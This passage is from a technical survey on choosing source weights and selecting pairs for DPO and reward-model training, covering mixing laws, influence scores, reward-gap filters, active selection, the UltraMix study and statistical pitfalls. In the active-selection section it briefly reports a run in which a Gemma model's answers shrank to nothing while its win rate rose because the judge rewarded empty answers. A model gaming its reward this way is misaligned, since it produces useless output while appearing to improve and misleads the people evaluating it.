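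Merging models could avoid most of the proxy runs. *MergeMix* (2026), which concerns midtraining, averages the parameters of separately trained models in different proportions and uses each average as a stand-in for a model trained on that mix. It reports matching or beating exhaustive manual tuning with a small fraction of the search compute, and it is one of the few methods tested against serious manual tuning. With five preference sources, merging would require five specialist models instead of 18 proxies. But in Corrado and colleagues' DPO experiments, merged specialists did well on chat and code and clearly less well in the other two setups, so a merged model might not reliably predict the results of joint training.

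### What the law would have to predict

In pretraining, a law usually predicts loss, which changes smoothly with the mix and varies little between runs. The obvious equivalent for preference training, DPO loss on held-out pairs, is a poor target because it can fall while both answers become less likely, and because it rewards agreement with wrong labels. Olmix's measure, bits per byte on correct answers, can get worse even when the model's actual replies improve if DPO lowers the probability of good answers along with bad ones.

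Driss and colleagues show how much the target can matter. They wanted a reward model that ranks chatbots in the same order as human votes, and measured the rank correlation between the two rankings.

| How the pair weights were set | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.541 |
| To lower the preference loss on target data | 0.565 |
| To improve the ranking | 0.625 |

All three models were trained on the same kind of loss and differed only in the goal of the weighting. Weighting to improve the ranking gave more than three times the improvement of weighting to reduce the preference loss. In nine further tests on chatbots left out of the weighting, the median correlations were 0.83, 0.88 and 0.95. The ranking measure was useful for choosing weights, but when Driss and colleagues trained the reward model directly on it, the correlation dropped to 0.325.

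A mixing law for DPO should therefore probably predict benchmark scores, which are noisier than losses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports training its best DPO setup with five random seeds and keeping the best run, because results can depend on the seed. With AutoMixAlign, two nearly identical variants differed by 0.56 points, while the scores of Tulu 3's fourteen published preference mixes spanned only 1.7 points. Those figures come from different models and benchmarks, but they suggest that noise could hide much of the difference between reasonable mixes. The $3(m+1)$ rule comes from a smoother measure, so the 18 runs it gives for five preference sources may be too few.

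The log-linear law for a single task can also only rise or only fall along a straight line between two mixes, so it can't represent a task that does best with a moderate amount of some source. An average over tasks can still have a best point in the middle, as in the code and web example, because some tasks improve along the line while others get worse. But the preference trials in *Olmo 3* suggest peaks on single tasks. The HumanEval+ score was highest with the base amount of code and lower both without code and with extra code. The other sources kept the same proportions to one another, so these three mixes lie on such a line. AlpacaEval followed the same pattern for chat data. Noise could account for the smaller differences, but if the peaks are real, the law would fit them badly no matter how many runs were used to fit it. A Gaussian process or RegMix's trees could represent a peak, though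 the trees would need many more runs.

A law fitted with one number of pairs may also predict the wrong mix for another, because DPO scores can fall with more data. The Olmo 3 team therefore tuned the shares with the total number of pairs fixed. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* similarly found that training on part of its 264,806 pairs was typically slightly better than using them all. Shorter proxy runs would save money, but they could lead to too much weight on sources that help early in training but do harm later.

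### Whether anyone has tried it

Nobody appears to have published a mixing law fitted to DPO or reward-model data. Djuhera and colleagues built a new DPO mix from their five datasets, but they did it by scoring and selecting individual pairs. The closest attempt to predict source weights from trial runs is *Thomson*'s automatic search over preference sources, which started near a hand-set mix.

Starting near a human choice fits what *Olmix* found in pretraining, where trials around a poor mix led to a worse result. If preference runs are few and noisy, a developer could go further and use the hand-set mix as $p_0$ in Olmix's penalty. The learned weights would then move away from that mix only where the trials predicted a large enough gain. The strength of the penalty would need tuning, and *Olmix* tested only the size-proportional mix as $p_0$.

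## Selecting individual pairs and letting the source shares follow

A developer can also leave the source weights unset, score every preference pair, and train on the pairs with good scores. Each source's share is then its share of the surviving pairs. If a fraction $s_i$ of source $i$ survives,

$$w_i = \frac{s_i\,|\mathcal{D}_i|}{\sum_j s_j\,|\mathcal{D}_j|}$$

Suppose the developer with 60,000 chat, 10,000 code and 2,000 safety pairs applies one cut-off to the whole pool.

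| | Chat | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs available | 60,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraction that survives | 20% | 70% | 50% |
| Pairs that survive | 12,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Share before selection | 83.3% | 13.9% | 2.8% |
| Share after selection | 60% | 35% | 5% |

Code's share is now two and a half times as large, although nobody decided that the model needed more code. The code pairs may be better, or the scoring model may simply give higher scores to code answers than to chat answers. A separate cut-off for each source keeps such a scoring bias from changing the shares, but then someone has to choose how much of each source to keep. Keeping the same fraction of every source gives size-proportional mixing again.

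Selection also can't add pairs to a small source. Even if every safety pair is kept, safety makes up only 10 per cent of a 20,000-pair training set. To reach the 20 per cent in the hand-set split without repeating pairs, the developer would have to shrink the whole set to 10,000 pairs.

### The influence score

The most direct way to value a pair is to train the model with and without it and compare the validation losses. Doing this for every pair would take one training run per pair, plus one on the full data. An influence score estimates the difference in loss from gradients.

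A small training step on a pair moves the model's parameters against the gradient of that pair's loss. If the gradient of the validation loss points in a similar direction, the same step lowers the validation loss too. To a first approximation, the drop equals the step size times the dot product of the two gradients, so the dot product can serve as the score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, work this out for DPO:

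$$I(z) = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; z) = \beta\,\sigma(-m_z)\;\, v \cdot d_z$$

Here $d_z$ is the gradient of the chosen answer's log probability minus that of the rejected answer, which is the direction that separates the two answers. The vector $v$ is the average of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,d$ over the validation pairs. The factor $\sigma(-m_z)$ shrinks a pair's gradient as its margin grows, so a pair that the model has already learned tends to score near zero. Swapping a pair's labels reverses $d_z$ and changes the sign of its score, which is why a low score can expose a mislabelled pair.

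The score depends heavily on the validation set. If nine-tenths of the validation pairs are chat, $v$ mostly points in the direction that helps with chat, and chat pairs tend to score well. A developer who selects pairs this way still chooses source weights, but indirectly, by choosing the validation set.

### The cost of scoring and the shortcuts

The original influence function also includes the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, to account for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix, which gives the formula above.

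Even this simplified score was slow to compute. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, scoring 5,000 pairs against 3,000 validation pairs took almost 10 hours on one H100 processor, or more than four seconds for each of the 8,000 pairs. At that speed, scoring Olmo 3's 260,000 Instruct pairs would take over 300 processor-hours, about half the estimated processor time for twenty mixing trials on a model eight times larger. Much of this time is probably avoidable, since Tulu 3's final run on an 8-billion-parameter model needed only about one processor-second per pair, including computing the gradient.

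Zhang and colleagues propose two substitutes that need no gradients. The first uses an auxiliary model trained on the validation set:

$$\text{LossDiff}(z) = \ell(\theta; z) - \ell(\theta_{\text{val}}; z)$$

If the auxiliary model is the current model after one small gradient step on the validation loss, this difference is the influence score times the step size. It has the same form as the excess loss in *AutoMixAlign*, except that the comparison model was trained on the validation set instead of the pair's own source.

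The second substitute is the pair's margin under the current model. It correlates positively with influence (0.67 in one test, against 0.77 for LossDiff in another), which is surprising because a larger margin shrinks the factor $\sigma(-m_z)$. Presumably, the pairs that a partly trained model already separates well also agree most with the validation pairs. Computing both substitutes took five minutes, compared with ten hours for the gradient method, but the five minutes exclude the short training runs that produce the two models.

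### Pruning a reward-model dataset

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) kept an approximation of the Hessian and used the influence scores to remove harmful pairs. They trained a reward model rather than a DPO model. Their data came from TL;DR, an OpenAI dataset in which people compared two summaries of the same text. To save compute, they omitted the texts being summarised and filtered out pairs of longer summaries, leaving about 8,500 pairs.

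The researchers fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, here 0.12 per cent of the total. This made the Hessian small enough to handle with an iterative method, without constructing the full matrix. They scored each training pair against 100 validation pairs, averaged the scores, removed the worst pairs and retrained from the original checkpoint.

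Removing the worst 10 per cent of the data gave the best result, an accuracy gain of 1.5 per cent over training on everything, but the gain was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about three points. Pruning by influence beat random pruning when 10 per cent was removed, and the model trained with 15 per cent removed did about as well as the unpruned one.

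The set-up may also have made pruning unusually easy. Without the original text as input, a model has no way to check whether a summary is accurate, so any label that depended on accuracy is effectively noise in training. A dataset that included the texts might have fewer pairs worth removing.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also tested the identity shortcut. It was better than the full method at finding the most helpful pairs. Removing the 30 per cent it ranked highest reduced the reward model to random guessing, compared with about 56 per cent accuracy when the full method's top 30 per cent were removed. But it was no better than random pruning at finding harmful pairs. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that the loss curves sharply around harmful pairs, which makes scores computed without the Hessian less accurate for them. This is a concern for any method that uses the identity to clean up preference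 data, although the evidence comes from one small dataset.

### Why the highest scores are not the best data

If the validation set were a perfect guide, a developer should keep the pairs with the highest influence. Zhang and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, using 5,000 pairs for training, 3,000 for validation and 300 for testing. They trained two small models with DPO for five passes, scored the training pairs after each pass, and split them into three equal groups by score. They then continued training from the same checkpoint on each group separately.

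Training on the lowest-scoring third of pairs did harm, raising the test loss and pushing the average test margin below zero. Training on the middle third steadily lowered the test loss and increased the margin. The highest-scoring third had a stranger effect, since the average margin kept growing even after the test loss stopped falling and began to rise.

Margin and loss can rise together when training helps some pairs at the expense of others. Take two test pairs that both have a margin of 1, for an average loss of 0.31. If training moves one to 5 and the other to −1, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss rises to 0.66, because the first pair's loss could fall by at most 0.31 while the second's rose to 1.31. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model overfits to a narrow set of preferences. They attribute this to the validation labels, which reflect the opinions of particular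 annotators and so give only a rough direction for what people prefer in general. The pairs that match that direction most closely may also match opinions peculiar to those annotators.

Their truncated influence function therefore keeps only the pairs whose influence falls between a lower and an upper cut-off. LossDiff-IRM, the version that needs less computation, keeps a pair if both substitutes fall in their middle ranges. Its selection overlapped with the gradient-based one by 70 to 78 per cent. This is a modest result, because two random selections of 64 per cent of the pairs, the fraction kept in most of the main experiments, would overlap by 64 per cent.

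Those experiments used the full UltraFeedback dataset. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the DPO model's answers to the starting model's, after correcting for length.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | Qwen3 8B, UltraFeedback | Qwen3 8B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 77.61 | 78.41 | 61.41 | 63.85 |
| Random 64% | 74.83 | 75.93 | 61.47 | 64.12 |
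| Best 64% by a separate reward model | 82.68 | 83.76 | 64.19 | 69.35 |
| 64% chosen by LossDiff-IRM | 83.97 | 87.08 | 67.32 | 71.52 |

LossDiff-IRM did best in every column. An ordinary reward-model filter, which ignores the model being trained, gave between about half and four-fifths of its gain. On a 410-million-parameter model, small enough to run the gradient-based version on, that version performed about the same as the LossDiff-IRM shortcut. The results also depend on cut-offs that someone has to choose, and the fraction of pairs kept ranged from 52 to 64 per cent between models.

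The selected pairs differed between models, with more overlap within a model family than across families. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that a pair's value depends on the model. If so, the best source shares also depend on the model, and a mix tuned for one model, whether learned or set by hand, may not suit another.

### Scores on different scales

These tests selected pairs from a single dataset. With several sources and several goals, the scores also have to be comparable. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a supervised fine-tuning experiment where the scores were not comparable. They used LESS, an earlier selection method, to score training examples for seven benchmarks. Some benchmarks produced much larger influence scores than others, even though each had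 the same number of validation examples. LESS therefore chose many examples for MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the resulting models often did worse on MMLU than models trained on random examples.

To see the problem in preference data, suppose the influence scores on chat validation pairs average 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and those on safety pairs average 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.0005. A pair that scores 0.012 on chat then outranks a pair that scores 0.003 on safety. But the chat pair is only half a standard deviation above the chat average, while the safety pair is four above the safety average.

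Dai and colleagues correct for this in two steps. They first rescale the scores for each validation example to have the same mean and spread. They then build the training set one example at a time, always adding the one that offers the largest improvement over the current selection on any single validation example. The table shows the average over the seven benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

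| Fraction of the data kept | Random | LESS | Rescaled and balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.4 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| 15% | 45.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 |

When 10 or 15 per cent of the data was selected, raw influence scores did worse than random choice, and the correction put them ahead again. With four passes over its 15 per cent, the balanced selection scored 47.1, against 46.9 for one pass over the full data. The gain came mainly from better instruction following, while the mathematics score was slightly lower. The correction also involves a choice of weights, because it treats every validation example as equally important. If each benchmark has the same number of examples, this is close to equal-share mixing of the validation data.

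DPO scores could be even less comparable. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ also appears in $v$, so validation pairs that the model has already learned contribute little to the direction. *DOG-DPO* (2026) selects safety pairs from several sources without using validation scores. It treats selection as a coverage problem and looks for pairs whose preference directions don't repeat one another, including directions that the sources don't share. Training on the 11.6 per cent of pairs it kept was competitive with training on all of them across six safety benchmarks, with a better balance than earlier selection methods. Because the benchmarks only test safety, the results are little evidence of how the method trades safety off against code or chat.

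### Selecting by the reward gap

A simpler score is the pair's margin, or reward gap, which is the difference between the rewards that a DPO model implicitly gives the two answers. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, compute the gap with an existing DPO model and keep the 10 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps. They reason that the two answers in such pairs are hard to tell apart and that these pairs produce larger gradients.

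They tested the rule on four preference datasets, first by training a reward model and then by training a model with DPO. The table gives the reward model's total accuracy on RewardBench, a set of labelled comparisons, and the DPO model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Dataset | Reward model: smallest gaps | Reward model: all pairs | Reward model: random 10% | DPO: smallest gaps | DPO: all pairs | DPO: random 10% |
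|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.56 | 70.08 | 68.82 | 17.92 | 17.84 | 16.58 |
| Skywork | 75.88 | 78.12 | 71.89 | 20.56 | 18.13 | 19.60 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.27 | 73.91 | 70.18 | 18.41 | 18.44 | 17.53 |
| RLHFlow | 75.24 | 75.62 | 73.92 | 19.85 | 18.74 | 18.57 |

The pairs with the smallest gaps gave better results than a random tenth of the data in every test. For reward models, though, training on the full dataset was better still on three of the four datasets. In the DPO tests, the starting model scored 2.57, so a random tenth of the data already gave most of the improvement, and choosing pairs by gap added about one point.

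The RLHFlow results suggest that the rule changes the mix as well as the difficulty. Compared with a random tenth, the selected pairs raised the reward model's accuracy on chat from 71.5 to 80.6 but lowered its accuracy on reasoning from 75.6 to 69.9. If reasoning pairs tend to have larger gaps, a single cut-off will remove more of them.

The gradient argument also doesn't match how Qi and colleagues select pairs. They argue that gradients are largest at a gap of zero, provided no gaps are negative, but they rank pairs by the signed gap, which puts the most negative ones first. In these pairs the scoring model scores the rejected answer higher, so either the pair is hard or its label is wrong. Scores from Djuhera and colleagues' reward model contradicted 20 to 30 per cent of the labels in UltraFeedback. If the DPO scorer's scores contradict the labels about as often, the 10 per cent of pairs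 with the smallest gaps all have negative gaps. It is surprising that this selection works as well as it does.

Other studies recommend nearly the opposite. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) finds that overly difficult pairs, identified by high validation loss, make alignment worse, and that larger models can use harder pairs. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) favour prompts where a model's preferences vary a lot from one pair of answers to another. They prove that this variance limits the size of a prompt's DPO gradient, so a model learns little from prompts whose answers all seem equally good. Training on the 10 per cent of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance worked better than training on the full set.

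Selecting only pairs with large reward gaps can also hurt performance. On HelpSteer3, a newer preference dataset, Djuhera and colleagues kept only the pairs with a reward gap above the 60th percentile, and the Llama model's average fell by 1.08 points. Keeping every pair whose chosen answer had the higher reward raised the average by 0.72 points. The second filter probably kept many more pairs, which may explain some of the difference.

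These studies use different scoring models, so a pair with a small score gap in one may have a large gap in another. Still, there is no agreement on whether to favour pairs with small or large gaps, and each choice could favour different sources. A developer would have to test several rules by training on the pairs each one selects, much as one tests source weights by hand.

### Active selection against random choice

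Selection can also happen before the pairs are labelled. In online DPO, which the Apertus 1.5 team used, a judge compares answers that the model writes during training. Active selection tries to choose the most informative pairs for the judge to compare. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one such method with choosing pairs at random.

The method first picks the prompts where the model is most uncertain, measured by the average negative log probability of its own answers. From the answers to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest implicit reward gap, whereas Qi and colleagues look for the smallest. Oh and colleagues kept the number of judgements and training steps the same for both methods. They used several models with up to 7 billion parameters and repeated each run with three random seeds.

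The table shows some of their results. The win rate is against the starting model, and the benchmark change is the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on seven standard tests. Two of the judges, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, are general models. The others are reward models, including DeBERTa, which was deliberately chosen as a weak judge.

| Task | Model | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
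|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Instruction following | Llama 3.2 3B | DeBERTa | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| Instruction following | Gemma 2B | Skywork | 53.0 | 56.0 | −9.63 | −9.40 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3 1.7B | Skywork | 60.9 | 61.5 | +1.18 | +0.29 |
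| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | Beaver | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | DeBERTa | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.35 | −0.39 |

Active selection gave no consistent gain over random choice, and with the GPT-5 judges random choice had the higher win rate every time. Active selection also took about 20 times as long, with each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model taking 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. Oh and colleagues suggest that a random sample of answers the model has just written is hard to improve on because those answers are already relevant to what it needs to learn.

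The main exception is Gemma 2B on harmlessness, where random selection sometimes led to a collapse. In one collapsed run with the Beaver judge, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while the win rate rose above 70 per cent, evidently because the judge was rewarding empty answers. Active selection avoided such collapses in the harmlessness tests.

This is weak evidence that active selection is protective, though. With the Beaver judge, the random runs had a mean change of −9.55 and a standard deviation of 15.90, which is about what one collapse in three runs would produce. On instruction following with the Skywork judge, Gemma lost as much accuracy under active selection as under random choice. In the Llama test with the DeBERTa judge, only active selection led to a large loss.

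These results cover one method for choosing which new answers to label, not influence scores or the selection of existing pairs from several sources. A pool of old datasets contains wrong labels, duplicates and answers from many different models, so a good scoring method has more to remove there. Random selection is still the right baseline, because a random sample of the pool is size-proportional mixing with fewer pairs. If a scoring method can't beat that baseline, neither its scores nor the resulting source shares help.

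### UltraMix: automatic scores with hand-set quotas

Djuhera and colleagues combined scores with quotas to build UltraMix, a DPO mix drawn from their five datasets. One of the five is TuluDPO, the mix that Tulu 3's developers chose by hand. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled each prompt's task, difficulty and quality, and a separate reward model scored both answers. The first filter kept a pair if the prompt was good and not very easy and the chosen answer had the higher reward. Djuhera and colleagues then removed the pairs whose chosen answers had the lowest rewards, along with duplicate prompts.

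They removed the bottom quarter in four of the datasets, but in Code-Preference-Pairs they kept only the top fifth so that code would not take up too much of the mix. This stricter cut-off is a source weight set by hand, though it looks like a quality threshold. With the same cut-off as the others, that dataset would have supplied nearly four times as many pairs and about 19 per cent of the filtered mix.

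| Dataset | Pairs available | Share of the pool | Share after filtering | Share of the final mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 | 62% | 68% | 81% |
| UltraFeedback | about 60,000 | 14% | 15% | 4% |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | about 55,000 | 12% | 6% | 7% |
| ORPO | 44,218 | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| HelpSteer | 10,681 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The filtered mix of 170,000 pairs was barely better than TuluDPO for Llama. For both Llama and Qwen, it scored lower than TuluDPO on the two programming tests and on IFEval. Djuhera and colleagues checked the task labels and found that the filter had removed too many information-seeking and reasoning prompts, which they associate with following instructions.

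They then restored pairs by task, first adding 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, and then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs, for which they accepted prompts of only average quality. The table gives the average over 14 benchmarks.

| Training data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 272,898 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
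| UltraMix, filtering only | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With mathematics and code restored | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| With instruction following restored | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Of the 2.08 points that Llama gained over TuluDPO, filtering contributed 0.20 and the restored pairs 1.88. For Qwen, filtering contributed 0.92 and the restored pairs 1.57. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance, because Djuhera and colleagues repeated the comparison on six more models and both additions raised the average on every one. The final mix beat TuluDPO by 1.1 to 2.5 points on all eight models, while the filtered mix fell below TuluDPO on two of them. The same selection helped all eight models even though Zhang and colleagues found that a pair's value depends on the model.

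A further test suggests that scores work better within a source than across sources. When Djuhera and colleagues removed only the pairs whose labels conflicted with the reward model's scores, average performance improved for each of the five datasets. Filtering TuluDPO, the best source, raised its average to 54.94 for Llama and 60.48 for Qwen, at least as high as their full filtered mix of all five. Applying the same filter to the pooled datasets gave only 51.74 and 57.77, well below unfiltered TuluDPO.

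Uncontrolled source shares are a plausible cause. The reward model agreed most often with the labels in Code-Preference-Pairs, so that dataset would lose the fewest pairs and make up a larger share of the mix. Training on it alone gave lower mathematics and reasoning scores than training on TuluDPO. But the pooled mix also did worse than TuluDPO on HumanEval, which is odd if it had more of the code data that raises that score. The Llama model scored 13.82 on MATH, lower than after training on any of the five filtered datasets alone. Something else may have gone wrong in that run.

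Restoring pairs changed both the number of pairs and the shares, so the two effects are hard to separate. Djuhera and colleagues think that mathematics and code scores depend more on the absolute number of pairs than on their share. The last step tests the shares better, since 3,000 pairs add only about 23 updates at their batch size of 128. However, it changed more than those 3,000 pairs. Multiplying the published shares by the size of each mix shows that the mix lost about 8,800 UltraFeedback pairs in this step and gained about 11,700 TuluDPO pairs. The two datasets share many prompts, so removing duplicates probably replaced one version of a pair with another.

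The published task shares don't resolve this either. One breakdown puts information-seeking prompts at 32.7 per cent of the final mix and another puts them at 38.7 per cent, and only the lower figure is compatible with adding 3,000 pairs. Training on 170,000 pairs with the final shares, and on 190,000 with the filtered shares, would show how much of the gain came from the quotas.

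## What the published comparisons do and do not test

Among published results on preference data, UltraMix comes closest to an automatic mix beating a hand-tuned one, but it differs from that comparison in two ways. Djuhera and colleagues set several of its quotas by hand, and the mix it beat, TuluDPO, takes its shares from the sizes of its sources. The table lists this result alongside the main comparisons from the preceding sections. An arm is one of the methods under comparison. The number of seeds is the number of times the researchers ran the training, each time with different random choices, such as the order of the data.

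| Training stage | Automatic method | Baseline | Equal compute? | Seeds per arm, where known | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | AutoMixAlign | Fixed rules | No, about twice the training | 1 | 0.6 to 6.3 points above the better rule |
| DPO variant | Robust group weights | Fixed rule | About equal | 5 | Worst group improved |
| DPO | UltraMix | Hand-chosen sources, untuned shares | Less training, extra scoring | – | 1.1 to 2.5 points higher on eight models |
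| DPO | LossDiff-IRM selection | Random choice | No, extra short runs | – | Win rate about 6 to 11 points higher |
| DPO | Smallest reward gaps | Random choice | No, extra scoring | – | Win rate about 1 point higher |
| Online DPO | Active selection | Random choice | No, 20 times as long per cycle | 3 | No consistent gain |
| Reward model | Learned pair weights | No weighting | No, extra runs to learn weights | 3 | Test loss 15% lower |
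| Reward model | Influence pruning | All pairs | No, extra scoring | – | Gain not significant |
| Fine-tuning | DomainPilot | Manual mix | No, uses an earlier run | – | Higher on all four benchmarks |
| Fine-tuning | Fitted law | Grid search | – | – | On par |
| Midtraining | MergeMix | Manual tuning | Less for the search | – | As good or better |
| Pretraining | Olmix | Fixed rule | No, extra proxy runs | – | About 12% better |
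| Pretraining | Aioli | Grid search | Less, no trial runs | – | Worse on four of six |
| Pretraining | LARE | Five hand-set multipliers | Less, one run | – | About the same |
| Pretraining | Bayesian reweighting | "Manual" weights | No, extra proxy runs | – | 2.75 points higher |
| Pretraining | UtiliMax | Manual Olmo mix | No, extra ratings | – | Better average rank |

None of the eight rows on preference data compares a learned mix with hand-tuned source weights, and there appears to be no other published comparison that does. *Thomson*'s automatic search began around a mix that people had specified, so the learned mix wasn't independent of the human one. The film-review test in *MPO* compared a learned weight with a hand-set grid, but the weights applied to finished models rather than data sources. The comparisons with an actual search over data weights all come from other training stages.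 The automatic methods in those comparisons mostly tied with the search or lost to it, although MergeMix did at least as well with much less compute.

### Weak baselines and unequal budgets

A baseline called "manual" or "human" may not have been tuned at all. Yuan and colleagues list manual weights under the name "Human" in their pretraining comparison on the Pile. *RegMix-D* (2026), which tests a variant of RegMix on 17 domains of the same text collection, uses that name for the Pile's original token distribution. If both mean the same thing, the 2.75 points in the table are a gain over the Pile's default shares, which nobody had tuned for these models or benchmarks. AutoMixAlign's headline gain of 9.42 points has a similar limitation, because it is measured against the weaker of two fixed rules.

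Tuning budgets can be unequal in either direction. AutoMixAlign uses about two training runs and the Olmo 3 team used at least twenty, so a direct comparison would give manual tuning ten times as many runs.

Using the same settings for every method can still favor one of them. Corrado and colleagues trained all their models at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for three passes. In *Tulu 3*, the better of two mixes depended on the learning rate, so a shared rate can suit one method more than another. A shared training length can also put ordinary DPO at a disadvantage, because it lacks AutoMixAlign's protection against overtraining. Choosing among saved checkpoints should remove part of this disadvantage.

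An automatic method may also have access to more data than its baseline. Driss and colleagues learned their pair weights from 6,796 comparisons on science, mathematics and coding that the unweighted baseline never used. They therefore included a second baseline, which trains on the general data and then fine-tunes on those comparisons directly. A test of source weights needs a similar baseline whenever the algorithm uses a validation set.

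### Changes that accompany the weights

AutoMixAlign both learns the source weights and clips the loss. On chat, code and safety, either change alone gave most of the full method's gain over equal-share mixing, so comparing the full method with ordinary DPO can't show how much the weights contributed.

UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, about 30 per cent fewer than TuluDPO. With 128 pairs per batch, one pass takes about 1,480 updates, compared with 2,130 for TuluDPO. *Olmo 3* found that some scores fall once DPO goes past a certain number of pairs, so training on fewer pairs could raise or lower scores regardless of which pairs remain. Training on a random 190,000 pairs from TuluDPO would measure this effect. The tests of LossDiff-IRM included a similar control, which used a random 64 per cent of UltraFeedback.

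### Averages dominated by a few benchmarks

A plain average gives the most influence to the benchmarks whose scores move furthest. AutoMixAlign's 9.42-point gain is almost entirely a coding result:

| Benchmark | Equal-share | AMA-R | Contribution to the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 47.50 | 48.43 | +0.19 |
| AlpacaEval | 11.78 | 17.77 | +1.20 |
| MBPP (coding) | 27.70 | 54.32 | +5.32 |
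| HumanEval (coding) | 37.80 | 55.49 | +3.54 |
| Toxigen (safety) | 99.99 | 95.91 | −0.82 |

The starting model scored 49.90 on MBPP and 50.46 on HumanEval. Equal-share mixing greatly lowered its coding scores, so most of the reported gain comes from avoiding that drop. On the other three benchmarks, AMA-R was ahead by an average of less than one point.

The first version of UltraMix is a milder case. On Llama, its average across 14 benchmarks was 0.20 points higher than TuluDPO's, but that lead depended on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. UltraMix scored 4.67 points higher than TuluDPO on TruthfulQA and lower on nine of the other benchmarks. Without TruthfulQA, its average would have been 0.14 points lower than TuluDPO's. The final version beat TuluDPO on 13 of the 14 benchmarks, and its average is still 1.74 points higher without TruthfulQA.

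### Selection noise

Trying several mixes and keeping the one with the highest score favours lucky runs. Suppose nine mixes are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution. The highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their common mean. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.7 points, the winner will on average look about one point better than it is.

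Even if nine candidate mixes and the base mix were all equally good, the best candidate would beat the base nine times out of ten, because each of the ten runs would be equally likely to come first. If all nine of Olmo 3's hand-written mixes beat their base, that would be stronger evidence, because if all ten mixes were equally good, the base would come last only one time in ten.

The problem remains even when the mixes really do differ. If the true quality of the nine mixes also has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the winner's score will be about 1.5 points above the average, and half of that lead will be luck.

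The spread of scores gives a rough check on whether the published differences could be noise. If 14 mixes were equally good, run-to-run variation would still separate the best and worst scores by an average of 3.4 standard deviations. The 14 mixes in *Tulu 3* span 1.73 points, so a run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.5 points could produce the whole spread. The 11 mixes in Olmo 3's removal and upsampling trials span 6.1 points, which would take a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so some of those differences are more likely to be real than the ones in *Tulu 3*.

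Selection noise affects algorithms too, for instance when researchers try several step sizes or cut-offs before settling on one. Djuhera and colleagues revised UltraMix twice after seeing its results on Llama and Qwen. Its final lead over TuluDPO averages 2.3 points on those two models and 1.4 on the six others. Selection noise would produce a smaller lead on the other six, though those models also differ in size and earlier training. UltraMix leads on all six, which is good evidence that its advantage isn't just luck.

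A winning set of source weights needs to be tested with new training runs, in case the original run was lucky, and on new benchmarks, in case the weights were fitted to the old ones. The Olmo 3 team used IFEval during development and held out IFBench, another test of following precise instructions, as an unseen check. Preference training changed the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's score by −0.4 points on IFEval and +6.6 on IFBench, so scores can change quite differently on two tests of nearly the same skill.

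### How many seeds a comparison needs

The number of seeds depends on the difference worth detecting, $\delta$, and the standard deviation between runs, $\sigma$. For two arms with equal numbers of runs, the usual approximation is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of seeds per arm. At a 5 per cent significance level, $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.84. If runs have a standard deviation of 0.7 points and the difference is 1 point, $n$ is 7.7, which rounds up to eight seeds per arm. A t-test needs about one more seed per arm because it estimates the variation from the same runs.

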